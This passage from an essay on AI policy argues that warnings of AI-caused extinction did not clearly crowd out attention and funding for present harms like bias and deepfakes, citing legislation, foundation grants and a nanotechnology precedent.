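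The most explicit decision to leave out a present harm came in February 2025, when the British government renamed its AI institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. But the government was also playing down the word "safety" at the time, and the new name stressed crime and national security, so extinction warnings probably did not cause the decision.

The policy record mostly counts against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract lawmakers from present harms. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. In the months after the extinction statement, members of Congress introduced bills on faked videos, election interference and workers' rights. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, including ones made with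 AI. It has not yet passed the bills inspired by fears of catastrophe.

Grants for work on AI's present effects also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations said they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present effects. But foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been well advanced before the statement came out.

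None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings, and present-harm groups might have received even more. Whether one counts shares or totals also matters. Suppose a committee spends ten hours a year on AI, eight of them on present harms. If extinction warnings help raise the total to thirty hours and present harms get half, their share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, but their time nearly doubles, from eight hours to fifteen.

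Something like this may have happened with nanotechnology. Christine Peterson, who ran an institute that promoted the technology, complained at the 2003 hearing that fear of distant dangers such as self-replicating machines was "spilling over" onto current research. Yet by 2006 the government planned to spend $38.5 million a year on nanotechnology's risks to health and the environment, about 4 per cent of the programme's budget. Fear of self-replicating machines didn't prevent this spending, and it may have helped by making legislators ask about safety at all.

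The heaviest losses for present-harm work in the United States came from the Trump administration. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed both the reporting rule for the most powerful models and the measures against discrimination. Two months later *Wired* reported that the government's standards institute had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers. People who worried about extinction and people who worried about bias had spent two years accusing each other of taking up the available attention. Both groups lost ground under an administration that thought their concerns were holding America back in the AI race.
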